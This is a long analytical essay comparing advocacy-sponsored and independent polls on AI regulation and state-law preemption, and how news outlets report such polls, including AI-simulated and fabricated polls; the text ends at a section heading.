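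The Tech Oversight Project overstated its results too. It reported in its press release that 45% of Americans believe AI will make the economy worse, but that 45% had disagreed that AI will "improve the economy," a group that includes anyone who expects it to make no difference. It also announced that voters "oppose preemption" by two to one. The poll found that margin against an outright ban on state AI laws, but it didn't cover the form of preemption in which a federal law replaces state rules on a few subjects.

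### Other polls on blocking state laws

In June 2025 the Institute for Family Studies asked voters whether they supported or opposed legislation in Congress to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years," the plainest question of any sponsor. It gave no arguments and allowed people to answer "not sure," which 27% did. The question fairly described the version the House had passed but didn't mention the Senate's revision, which some people might have found more acceptable because it let a state keep regulating if it gave up the federal money. The institute, which opposed the provision, published the question in full. With 763 respondents, the poll's margin of error would be about ±3.5 points before any allowance for weighting, so its 37-point lead is far too large to be due to chance.

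A Common Sense Media release reported three levels of opposition to the same proposal, all from one poll. In the poll, 59% opposed including the ten-year block in the budget bill. A larger share, 70%, said Congress should not prohibit state rules when the reason given was that doing so could roll back protections for children and teenagers online. And 81% agreed that AI's advances are exciting but risky, and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." This last item is about as one-sided as anything in TechNet's questionnaire. The 59% figure is the one to rely on.

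The Institute for Family Studies' largest survey came in January 2026, after the executive order, and covered almost 6,200 people nationally and in six states. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) acknowledge that the institute had repeatedly warned against preemption, but write that they tried to make the survey "definitively unbiased." As evidence, they report that several respondents complained it was biased in favor of AI companies.

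Those complaints are weak evidence of neutrality. People who dislike AI may think a question favors the industry whether or not it does. People who leave comments also tend to have strong feelings, and Toscano and Stone didn't formally count the comments by type. A better argument for the survey is that its results resemble those of other surveys. It found that 62% of voters wanted states to be "free to regulate" how businesses and households use AI, a little higher than the Tech Oversight Project's 57%. But the item was about using AI, and the appealing phrase "free to" may have raised support.

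The survey's experiment is more informative. Each respondent considered a hypothetical candidate for Congress, who was randomly assigned a party, Democratic or Republican, and one of three policies to support. One of the policies was limiting state regulation of AI. Respondents said whether the candidate's position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone warn that people are poor judges of how they would vote, but the random assignment still allows a fair comparison between policies.

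Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best. Republican-leaning voters nationally were fairly neutral about it, and those in strongly Democratic states liked Republican candidates better for supporting it. Toscano and Stone report these mixed results, but they also write that both Republican and Democratic voters clearly prefer candidates who oppose preemption, and that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" win votes. Their findings for Republicans in strongly Democratic states contradict both claims.

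### Why voters can want both

A federal standard can be a floor, which every state must meet but may exceed, or a ceiling, which replaces state rules and stops states from adding more. Someone who wants a floor would naturally choose a national policy over 50 separate ones and also oppose a ban on state laws. That person would be in both TechNet's majority and the Tech Oversight Project's without contradiction.

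Demand Progress's poll found many such people. In one question, 86% chose mandatory minimum national safety standards for advanced AI over letting developers decide whether their models are safe. In the next, 52% said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. Those shares add up to 138%, so at least 38% of the sample must have given both answers.

Later, Demand Progress asked directly whether a federal standard should be a floor or a ceiling. A minimum standard that states could add to got 53%, a single national standard with no additions got 34%, and 13% weren't sure. These opinions could produce both headlines. The 53% who wanted a floor would mostly side with the states if the alternative was a ban on state rules, giving a result close to the Tech Oversight Project's. If just under 60% of them preferred a national policy to 50 separate state ones, and the unsure split evenly,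 support for the national policy would reach TechNet's 71%.

The question about a floor also has problems. It followed several questions about Republicans trying to attach preemption to the defense bill, and the option to let states add rules ended with "if they want to," which makes that option sound easygoing. Only 1,529 of the 2,257 respondents answered the floor question. The number answering fell with each question near the end, which suggests that people were quitting, and those who stayed may have been more interested in the subject or more comfortable with the survey's politics. Still, the split is almost identical to the 52% to 35% from the earlier question.

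Answers to the floor question also differed by party, which the headlines don't show. Democrats preferred a floor by 61% to 24%, while Republicans preferred a single standard by 46% to 38%. TechNet, by contrast, reported that 76% of registered Republicans and 72% of registered Democrats wanted a single national policy.

Common Sense Media's poll also found that 73% wanted both states and the federal government to regulate AI. Like the 86% in Demand Progress's poll, this figure came from an opponent of preemption and shows that opposing a ban on state laws doesn't mean opposing national rules.

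The main independent result supports part of each side's case. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a random-sample survey of 1,330 adults, conducted in February and March 2026, on whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. In it, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure. Among people who picked a side, 78% wanted the federal government to lead, compared with 75% in TechNet's poll, so TechNet didn't create the preference for national action.

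But a third of the public had no opinion, and TechNet's format gave them no way to say so. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 42% weren't sure. The center's press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), reports the 52% without mentioning the third who weren't sure, so advocates aren't the only ones who leave out the undecided. A person can also want Washington to "take the lead" and still want states to be free to go further, which is how Democrats in particular answered in Demand Progress's poll.

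The center didn't repeat the question in its second survey of 2026, held in June and July. All of these national polls therefore predate the FRONTIER Act, and their wording doesn't fit it well. The bill would stop states from adding obligations on three subjects but would leave their laws protecting minors alone, so neither "a single national policy" nor "blocking states from regulating AI" describes it. Common Sense Media's respondents who worried about losing protections for children might accept it, and TechNet's respondents who disliked the idea of 50 different policies might find that it leaves too many of them in place. Trahan's more recent proposal for floor preemption is close to the option that got 53% in Demand Progress's poll, but respondents there weren't told what the federal minimum would require.

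## How advocates' AI polls compare with independent ones

The SB 1047 and preemption polls conflicted mainly because their questions described different things, so they don't show whether advocates' AI polls generally favor their sponsors. A better test is to compare advocates' and independent polls on broad subjects that both have covered, such as whether AI is developing too fast. In 2026, groups that want more regulation got higher figures than independent pollsters on some of these subjects and lower figures on others. That is reassuring, but the comparisons are too few and too inexact to estimate the sponsor effect reliably.

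### How to estimate a sponsor effect on issues

With enough AI polls, a researcher could estimate the sponsor effect using a regression, a calculation that divides the differences between results among several possible causes:

support = baseline + topic + date + wording + firm + sponsor + error

"Support" is the percentage who favor regulation on one question. "Topic" is how many points a subject such as safety testing adds to or subtracts from the baseline. "Wording" is the combined effect of features the researcher records, such as whether the question mentions a danger, includes opponents' arguments or offers "not sure." "Sponsor" is zero for independent pollsters and has its own value for each kind of advocate. A value of +5 for safety groups would mean their results are five points higher than independent ones that match them in every other recorded respect.

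Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI polls. The main difficulty is that sponsors choose their own questions, so the wording and the sponsor usually change together. Suppose every safety group mentions bioweapons, no independent pollster does, and the safety groups' figures average 10 points higher. The data then show only this:

wording effect + sponsor effect = 10

Mentioning bioweapons might add all, some or none of the 10 points. More polls of the same kind wouldn't show how many. The researcher needs some safety-group questions that don't mention bioweapons, or some independent ones that do.

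Even with such polls, it isn't obvious that researchers should adjust for wording. Much of a sponsor's influence comes through the wording of the questions, so adjusting for it removes much of what researchers want to measure. Without the adjustment, however, they would attribute the effect of every wording difference to the sponsor, including innocent differences. The sensible course is to run the comparison both ways and treat the gap between the results as a rough measure of what sponsors gain by writing the questions.

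It can also be hard to separate the polling firm's effect on results from the sponsor's. AIPI runs its own polls, so its methods and its interests always occur together. Morning Consult's polls for TechNet and the Tech Oversight Project are more useful for this, because one firm worked for two sponsors with opposite aims.

### Too few repeated questions

The calculation also needs many questions on the same subject from different organizations. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database covering 50 countries, holds 1,785 questions and sorts similar ones into 37 groups. Those groups contain 856 questions, fewer than half the total, and the largest cover general feelings about AI and its effects on people's lives. Only 45 questions are in the ten groups on support for particular policies. Four of these are about mandatory safety testing, and they come from two organizations.

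In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on another database, with about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. They list the lack of high-quality tracking studies, which repeat the same questions over time, among the main gaps in the research.

AIPI's June 2026 poll gives an idea of how many questions a researcher would need. It covered federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If other organizations' questions vary as much, the number needed from each side, for a sponsor effect to be twice its standard error, is:

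questions per side = 2 × (2 × 6 / sponsor effect)²

Detecting a sponsor effect of 5 points would take about 12 questions each from advocates' polls and independent ones. Detecting an effect of 3 points, the top of the typical range for sponsor effects on support in election polls, would take 32. Each question should come from a separate poll, because questions within one poll share the same respondents and author. AIPI describes its different framings as split-sample experiments, but its toplines give no half-sample sizes, so it seems that everyone answered all eight questions.

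Dates complicate the comparison as well. Since 2022, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked, in the same words, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. An advocate's poll from 2023 could therefore differ by 14 points from an independent one from 2022 even if the sponsor had no effect.

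A few organizations have deliberately repeated questions. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 American adults in what it called a conceptual replication of a YouGov poll. It covered the same ideas, including a pause on some AI research and whether AI needs a regulator like the one for drugs. Epoch AI (2026) has started a monthly survey with a fixed set of core questions, mostly about how people use AI, though several differ from those in its polls earlier in the year.

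Advocates could cheaply make their polls easier to compare with independent ones by starting each poll with an anchor question, copied word for word from an independent survey such as Pew's. Any gap between the two results would reflect the sample and the polling firm rather than the advocate's wording. AIPI's 2023 exercise with YouGov was not such a test because it used AIPI's questions.

### Advocates and independents on the same subjects

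Because the polls share no anchor questions, the best available comparison uses questions that roughly match. Most of the independent polls used random samples. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from its random-sample panel (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and Fox News drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation instead used opt-in panels, including one from Cint, the company that supplies AIPI's respondents.

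Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) includes results from March on whether the government is doing enough about AI, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September 30, covers safety standards and human survival. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) is the closest match to AP-NORC on the pace of development.

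*AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the AI Policy Institute's June poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports the results of the other advocate's poll, which was for a new organization that Alex Bores launched after losing a race for Congress in which the AI industry had made him a top target.

| Subject | Pollster (2026) | What the question offered | Result |
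|---|---|---|---|
| General mood | Pew Research Center, June | More excited, more concerned, or equally both, about AI in daily life | 52% concerned, 9% excited |
| General mood | AIPI, June | Excited about AI's growth or concerned about its risks, with a neutral option | 56% concerned, 18% excited |
| Regulation | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI | 74% no, 13% yes |
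| Regulation | Fox News, May | How urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent |
| Regulation | AIPI, June | Required safety measures for advanced models, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Safety checks | Program for Public Consultation, February | A government-designed test for new AI programs that make high-impact decisions | 78% in favor, 22% opposed |
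| Safety checks | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Requiring independent safety standards, even if AI development slows | 86% in favor, 9% opposed |
| Safety checks | AIPI, June | Formal review before wide release, or light-touch oversight | 68% to 20% |
| Pace | Pew Research Center, February | Too quickly, too slowly, about right, or not sure | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| Pace | AP-NORC, September | Too fast, too slow, or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
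| Pace | Bores's organization, September | Whether AI is moving too fast | Half said yes |
| Threat | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not |
| Threat | AIPI, June | Agree or disagree that losing control of AI is a serious risk Congress should address | 84% agreed, 7% disagreed |

The advocates got higher figures than the independents on mood, regulation and threat, and lower ones on safety checks and pace.

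AIPI's question about concern and excitement over AI is its closest match to one asked by an independent pollster, Pew. AIPI found slightly more concern than Pew but twice as much excitement, so concern led by 38 points in AIPI's poll and by 43 in Pew's. The polls' different middle options explain some of the differences in these results. Pew offered "equally concerned and excited," which 37% chose, while AIPI offered "totally neutral," which 19% chose. AIPI's respondents had also just answered 13 other questions about AI, several of which mentioned bioweapons or loss of control. That could have raised concern, but concern's lead was no larger in AIPI's poll than in Pew's.

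AIPI found 68% support for safety checks, 18 points below the 86% Quinnipiac found. AIPI's respondents first read a warning that too much regulation could create red tape and slow innovation, and a suggestion that the most advanced models may need a review like the one for new drugs. They could also answer "not sure," which 12% did. Among those who took a side, 77% of AIPI's respondents and 91% of Quinnipiac's favored the safety option. Quinnipiac's phrase "independent safety standards" is also easier to support than a government review, because it doesn't specify who would set the standards.

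Independent pollsters also write leading questions. The Program for Public Consultation's 78% is close to AIPI's 77%, but its question was more one-sided than AIPI's. The Program told respondents that a test would help ensure data privacy and prevent unintended bias, gave them no reason to oppose one, and left hardly anyone undecided.

The independent polls have the most similar results, and the most similar wording, on whether AI is moving too quickly. Pew found that 63% thought so and AP-NORC 64%, seven months apart, and Fox News found that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. The poll for Bores's organization got a lower figure, although the organization presumably would have liked a higher one.

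Poll results diverge on whether to stop AI development. Quinnipiac gave people four options in September, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI, not stop it. In AIPI's poll, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to required safety measures by 66% to 21%. An advocate could therefore quote 21%, 30% or 63% as support for stopping without misquoting any poll. The 21% and 63% figures come from the same AIPI respondents, who were asked about almost identically worded bans.

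AIPI's 84% on loss of control is higher than Quinnipiac's 73% on human survival, but AIPI's item had two of the flaws that split-ballot experiments have exposed. It used an agree-or-disagree format, and it joined a claim about risk to a demand that Congress act. Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were only somewhat concerned, and being concerned about a possibility is different from expecting it. When Quinnipiac asked people to compare dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

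This suggests that AIPI's general results don't lean heavily toward regulation, but it doesn't show that every advocate's polls, or all of AIPI's questions, are unbiased. The comparison also provides little evidence about opponents of regulation, because the polls by TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce mostly concerned a single bill or which government should make the rules, rather than these general subjects.

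### When the question states a cost

Quinnipiac's question on safety standards included the words "even if it slows down AI development." For most respondents the phrase described a second benefit, since 77% in the same poll wanted companies to stop or slow down. Supporters of regulation often point out that majorities still back it when a question mentions a drawback, but slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly.

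Other common trade-offs are similarly easy. Fox News asked voters to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, and they chose the public interest by 80% to 19%. Few people feel that they personally lose anything when a company innovates less. In AP-NORC polling, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), while about half said this of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. The lopsided trade-off results may therefore partly reflect real opinion, since the arguments that industry groups rely on matter less to the public than control and jobs do.

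Questions about international cooperation show how much a real drawback can matter:

- The Program for Public Consultation tested a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, with no arguments against it, and 77% were in favor and 22% opposed.
- AIPI proposed shared safety standards with other countries but included opponents' warnings that foreign governments could gain influence and China could race ahead. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed and 19% unsure.
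- Fox News offered a choice between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and voters split 51% to 49%.

AIPI's "not sure" option explains part of the difference between the first two, but even among people who took a side, AIPI's figure was 68%. Here the advocate's estimate is between two independent ones, and how each pollster presented the alternative seems to matter more than who paid for the poll.

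The conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* measures trade-offs better because it makes people weigh several features at once. Respondents in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. The experiment randomly varied whether each proposal put innovation or safety first, gave authority to government or companies, and worked at the national or international level.

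Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first, which implies win rates of roughly 56% and 44%, since the average proposal wins half the time. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other two features, and the United States was among the countries with the strongest preference for safety. Americans also preferred government authority to company authority, but they had no clear preference between national and international rules, much as in the Fox News poll.

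The 12-point gap is far smaller than Fox News's 61-point lead for protecting the public. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a proposal in the experiment could lose because of its other features. Still, the experiment shows that a preference can be real and widespread without determining most of people's choices. Judging proposals with several features is closer to how voters encounter an actual bill, which combines things they like with things they don't.

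Even the experiment left out costs people would feel themselves, such as higher prices, higher taxes or fewer local jobs. The Chamber's poll on SB 1047 did mention lost jobs, but its other flaws make it a poor test of how much such costs matter.

### How low AI ranks

Voters can agree that AI needs rules without considering it a priority. Bores's organization asked 1,502 registered voters about 13 issues, and AI ranked last, even though half of them thought AI was moving too fast. The result is more believable because the sponsor would have preferred the opposite. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, similarly ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues.

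Fox News's finding that 77% considered AI regulation extremely or very urgent doesn't contradict this. Its question was about AI regulation alone, and people can call almost any serious problem urgent when they don't have to compare it with issues such as prices or health care, as they do in a ranking. Advocates who want to show that voters care about AI will naturally prefer the urgency question, while their opponents will prefer the ranking.

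AIPI found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but someone can expect that without caring about AI. Neither party seems to have a clear advantage on the issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

### Anthropic's poll and support for a particular bill

Anthropic, an AI company, paid for the Massachusetts poll of July 2026, in which 75% of voters supported a bill to regulate AI companies. The poll doesn't fit the usual division between industry and safety groups, because Anthropic, according to GBH, has long favored stronger oversight than many of its competitors do. A regression with a single "industry" category would average this result with the Chamber's 28% on SB 1047 and produce a sponsor effect that described neither poll. It would be better to code each sponsor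 by its position on the proposal. Anthropic would then belong with AIPI on the Massachusetts bill, and its poll would deserve the same suspicion as any other from a bill's supporters.

In the poll, 75% of voters supported the bill as a whole, but average support for nine separate provisions was 56%. These included updating safety plans every year, reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and paying up to $1 million for each violation. Most likely, a general description appeals to people who are unsure about the details. Some may also have liked most of the provisions and disliked one or two. The poll also found that 82% thought AI could create "serious risks" without safeguards, but this measures worry about dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks, not support for the bill.

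The independent polls make the direction of opinion fairly certain. Every independent result in the table on mood, regulation, safety checks, pace and threat leans toward caution, often by a wide margin, and so do the advocates' results. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of adults agreed AI safety should be subject to rules, but they were divided over who should make them. Support for a particular law depends on such details, so a general poll can't measure it, whoever paid for the poll.

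A good estimate of support for the Massachusetts bill would need a question that described the main provisions together, included the fines and the opponents' case, and offered "not sure" as an answer. The result would probably be below 75%, but the published figures don't show by how much.

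## How journalists report sponsored polls

Most people who learn about a sponsored AI poll do so from a news story and never see the topline. Sponsors often give the results to one outlet first, which can then call its story an exclusive. The reporter usually also gets a memo or release in which the sponsor has chosen the headline number and explained what it means. When the first story appears, no other newsroom has had a chance to check the poll. The California Chamber of Commerce, for instance, got its SB 1047 figures into a Politico newsletter before it had published the question.

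### Three AI exclusives

In 2024, TIME reported on a poll, shared exclusively with it by AIPI, about whether the United States should race China to build powerful AI. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. TIME named AIPI, described it as a nonprofit advocating "a more cautious path," and gave the sample size and margin of error.

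TIME also quoted enough of the answer options for an attentive reader to notice a problem, but didn't point it out. The careful approach was paired with a specific benefit, keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Respondents who wanted both to beat China and to keep those tools from terrorists had no way to say so. TIME also wrote that voters may be skeptical of open-source AI, but gave no figure.

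TIME mentioned polling by "the AIPI and others," but every figure in the story came from AIPI, including one that showed voters preferring to slow AI down rather than speed it up by 82% to 8%. Pew Research Center had found in 2023 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The questions differ, but Pew's result would have given readers a more measured picture. TIME quoted only AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, who was fairly open about how the result came about. He said people want a third way between stopping AI and giving companies free rein "when we present that in the polling."

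In September 2026, Gold had an exclusive in Semafor on the poll for Alex Bores's new organization. Gold named Bores and explained that the AI industry had made him a top target, so readers could guess what he wanted. Gold opened by reporting that voters think the American public should decide the future of AI, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley." Few people would side with the billionaires, so the exact wording of the question matters a great deal, but the opening only paraphrased it. To Gold's credit, the second paragraph included a result that didn't suit the sponsor, AI's last place among 13 issues.

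The headline "The public wants a say in AI development" appeared a day after Fortune used Bores's slogan in a headline with nearly the same wording, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026). Bores told Fortune that in the politics of AI, "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs," which is also true of issue polls.

The July 2026 Axios story on the Little Tech Association's poll was the most open about the sponsor's interest. It said the findings were "clearly aligned" with the group that paid for them, and a "Reality check" near the end explained that the group exists to put checks on large technology companies. It named the association's largest funders, including Y Combinator and Yelp, and gave the poll's dates and sample size. But it paraphrased the questions and cited no independent poll. It reported that 68% supported using existing antitrust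 laws against tech companies and only 3% opposed it, without mentioning how the other 29% answered.

All three stories named the sponsor, but not every outlet does. The free part of the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* attributes the result to "a new large-scale survey." People without a subscription read that voters overwhelmingly want a federal AI agency, but not who sponsored the survey.

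### Showing the questions

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, covers five national polls by independent pollsters and prints the question under each result. The share saying that AI is moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

The highest and lowest figures came from polls only about a week apart. Both asked whether AI companies should stop, slow down, continue or speed up development. In the CBS News/YouGov poll, 55% chose stopping or slowing down, compared with 77% in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac had added "until their safety can be evaluated" to the options for stopping and slowing down. The pollsters also recruited respondents differently, so the phrase may not explain the whole 22-point gap. Neither pollster was campaigning for an AI law, yet a story citing only one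 of the polls would have given readers quite a different impression from a story citing only the other.

### What newsroom standards require

Several large news organizations have written rules for polls from interested parties. The Associated Press (AP) publishes a stylebook that many American newsrooms follow, and *For Newsrooms* (2018) reprints its chapter on polls. Under the AP's rules, a poll should generally come from a source with no stake in the result, and its sponsor must disclose the questions, results and method. Journalists should state in every story who paid for the poll. Polls paid for by interest groups "should be carefully evaluated and usually avoided."

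CNN's 2019 standards, which KXLF published in full in *CNN debuts new polling standards as 2020 race heats up* (2019), exclude polls by campaigns or by anyone with "a financial or advocacy interest in the outcome." Other pollsters have to answer 16 questions about their methods. In *CNN's Transparency Questionnaire* (2022), Emerson College Polling answered the question "Who paid for the survey and why was it done?" with "Emerson College Polling" and gave no reason for the survey.

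According to *ABC News' polling methodology and standards* (Langer, 2025), the network can report polls from sponsors with a stake in the results, but it requires the sponsor's identity, the full questionnaire and the complete results. It then checks the questions for leading wording or order, and the press release for "inaccurate or selective conclusions." It rejects samples recruited entirely through opt-in panels.

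The New York Times once had a similar rule that opt-in samples did not meet its standards "regardless of the number of people who participate" (Langer, *Survey Reporting Standards*, 2009). The Times began reviewing its standards in 2014, after it had used results from YouGov's online panel. In 2026, it kept several dubious election polls out of its coverage, citing "basic transparency and professionalism standards" (*Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics*, a Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

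CNN's rule would have barred all three AI exclusives, and AP's would have required a good reason to run them. The TIME and Axios polls would also have failed ABC's sampling test. TIME called the sample representative without explaining how AIPI found the respondents. In an essay for Nieman Reports, Gary Langer, ABC's former polling director, warns journalists not to settle for "a vague claim of representativeness."

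CNN's rule is easy to apply, but it would leave a newsroom with little to report on many bills. Of the polls of California voters on SB 1047 described above, it would have ruled out all but the universities' poll, which began about two weeks after the Legislature's final vote. ABC's checks on content are more useful for issue polls because they test for the faults found in sponsored polls. An editor comparing releases with toplines would have caught both TechNet's missing word "national" and the Tech Oversight Project's misreported result on the economy. CNN's rule saves time by rejecting both polls unread, but the audience learns nothing from it.

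Langer also thinks that suspecting only interested parties "lacks nuance," because some advocacy groups do unbiased research and some universities and news organizations publish junk. One of the worst examples was an American Medical Association poll on spring break. AP reported that 74% of college women and graduates said the trips led to more sexual activity. But 71% of the women surveyed had never been on one and were repeating what they had heard. ABC declined the story, and AP withdrew its own almost three months later.

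By 2009, ABC had vetted 561 data providers and rated 272 of them, nearly half, "not airworthy." It considered only 84 fully acceptable. Langer admits that a newsroom that refuses a poll gives up a story that its competitors may run. The temptation to accept is greatest with an exclusive, because the sponsor can offer it to someone else.

Campaign polls get into the news in the same way. The Nation (2024) criticized Newsweek's coverage of a poll showing a close Arizona Senate race between Kari Lake and Ruben Gallego. It complained that Newsweek had largely ignored that the National Republican Senatorial Committee paid for the poll and that four other recent polls had Gallego ahead by 5 to 11 points. CJR noted that the New York Times itself quoted a Colorado campaign's internal poll in a 2014 news story.

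### Do readers discount sponsored polls?

Rules about naming sponsors assume that readers will use the information. The experiments closest to this question suggest that readers react to who is behind a poll, but at least as much to whether they like the result.

*Opinion Polls in Context* (Su and McLeod, 2022) tested how people judge a poll when a politician cites it. In the first experiment, 141 students read an invented poll result that a growing majority of Americans supported expanding the wall on the Mexican border, either as a plain statement or in a tweet by Donald Trump. Su and McLeod also randomly varied whether the message credited Gallup or just "a recent poll." Students rated the poll's accuracy and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Putting the result in Trump's tweet lowered its rating by about 1.5 points.

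That is a large effect, but these students rated Trump 30 out of 100 on average, so they may have been reacting to him more than to politicians in general. The second experiment was better balanced, with 459 Democrats and Republicans recruited online in September 2020. Its invented poll found a majority either for or against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In some versions, Joe Biden tweeted the favorable result or Trump tweeted the unfavorable one.

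People rated a poll about 1.2 points higher when it agreed with their party's side. They rated polls about 0.6 points lower on average when they appeared in a tweet, which also widened the gap between ratings of welcome and unwelcome results. Naming the polling firm narrowed that gap. Democrats rated welcome polls 1.55 points above unwelcome ones, compared with 0.62 for Republicans. Only Democrats rated polls significantly lower for being in a tweet.

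In Su and McLeod's experiment, Biden always tweeted the result Democrats liked and Trump the one Republicans liked, so the experiment can't separate trust in the politician from liking the result. Su and McLeod also find that people who rated the poll as credible thought its position was more popular and were more likely to hold it themselves. But everyone read some version of a poll, so the experiment can't show what people would have thought without one.

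Naming a well-known pollster didn't reliably make a poll more credible. Crediting Gallup raised ratings by almost a point in the first experiment, but in the second, naming the firm made no significant difference to either party's average rating. Sponsors of AI polls can hire a familiar firm such as YouGov, but the experiments give only modest support to the idea that the firm's name alone will persuade readers.

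*When polls disagree*, listed among the Annenberg Public Policy Center's publications, reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample before the 2016 presidential election. People found polls more credible when their preferred candidate was ahead, but this bias was weaker when the polls differed in objective signs of quality. More educated people were better at identifying the good polls, and less educated people showed less bias when they saw polls of varying quality. These findings give journalists a reason to report several polls together with their methods, as Hendrix did.

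Su and McLeod varied who quoted a poll but not who paid for it, so we can learn little from their results about how much readers would discount a poll by AIPI or TechNet. They also chose issues that divide the parties, while support for AI rules crosses party lines. I expect people to judge AI polls by whether they already worry about AI, but the experiments didn't test that. Naming the sponsor helps only if readers know what the sponsor wants. Readers could easily mistake the "AI Policy Institute" for a university department, so TIME's brief description of its aims was useful.

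### Simulated respondents

On March 19, 2026, Axios published an interview about maternal health that cited new findings about whom Americans trust, produced for the Arkansas nonprofit Heartland Forward. Aaru, the company that did the research, had used AI programs to simulate Americans' answers instead of surveying people. Axios later updated the story (*Olivia Walton*, 2026) to add that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm."

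Heartland Forward, the sponsor, disclosed the method in its release as "large-scale simulation-based polling," but it described Aaru in the same sentence as surveying adults across the United States. Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 67.7% of rural "respondents," which were computer programs, had personal or secondhand experience of complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated another figure from the simulation, citing the nonprofit's claim that 88% of Americans recognize maternal mortality as a serious issue.

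FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, excludes simulated ones. One reason, according to its *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), is that simulating more respondents only adds draws from the same model, whereas interviewing more people adds information about the public. The usual formula would give 50,000 simulated respondents a margin of error of about ±0.4 points, but if the model is wrong by 10 points, the result will be too.

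FiftyPlusOne cites a February 2026 paper in which every model tested overestimated Kamala Harris's favorability. It accepts that simulations may become very accurate, perhaps soon, but argues that they would still be predictions of what people think. That distinction is reasonable, and it is especially important for polls on AI policy, where an AI model would be predicting the public's opinion of AI.

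### Fabricated polls

In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published three election polls it had made up. One showed Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass leading her challenger, Nithya Raman, by nearly 12 points, and Bass cited it as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum. The California Post and several local television and radio stations were also fooled, according to Mountain View Voice's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026). After a Los Angeles Times reporter asked questions, Median withdrew the polls and called them a "social experiment." Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, later said he had wanted to see whether fake polls could spread that easily.

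AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication two days after the retraction. It advised journalists to ask about methods and to take particular care when results are "novel or unexpected." That advice fits the Los Angeles poll, whose result was surprising given Bass's low approval ratings. It would have helped less in Wisconsin, where Median put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in the Democratic primary for governor, which she lost by half a point. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) pointed out that the Wisconsin poll agreed with the general view that Hong was the clear favorite.

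Asking about methods worked better. NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a 'Social Experiment'* reports that the document on the Los Angeles race was three pages long and had one sentence on methodology. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the New York Times and FiftyPlusOne both left out Median's polls because the firm hadn't disclosed basic information, such as who ran it, and didn't reply to their questions. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne acknowledged that a more careful faker might have given plausible answers.

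A rule against interested sponsors would not have stopped Median, which advertised "no partisan clients, no campaign or party money." Real firms can also evade such a rule by hiding their clients. Strength In Numbers' *A troubling trend of fake polls* reports that two firms had been polling for campaigns while presenting the results as nonpartisan public surveys. AIPI and TechNet did put their names on their polls, whatever the faults of their questions. Decision Desk HQ's *Polling methodology* requires a firm to identify its principal members publicly before its polls can enter the site's averages. That requirement would have kept Median out, but it wouldn't reveal a client that a genuine firm hid.

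## How legislators and lobbyists use sponsored polls

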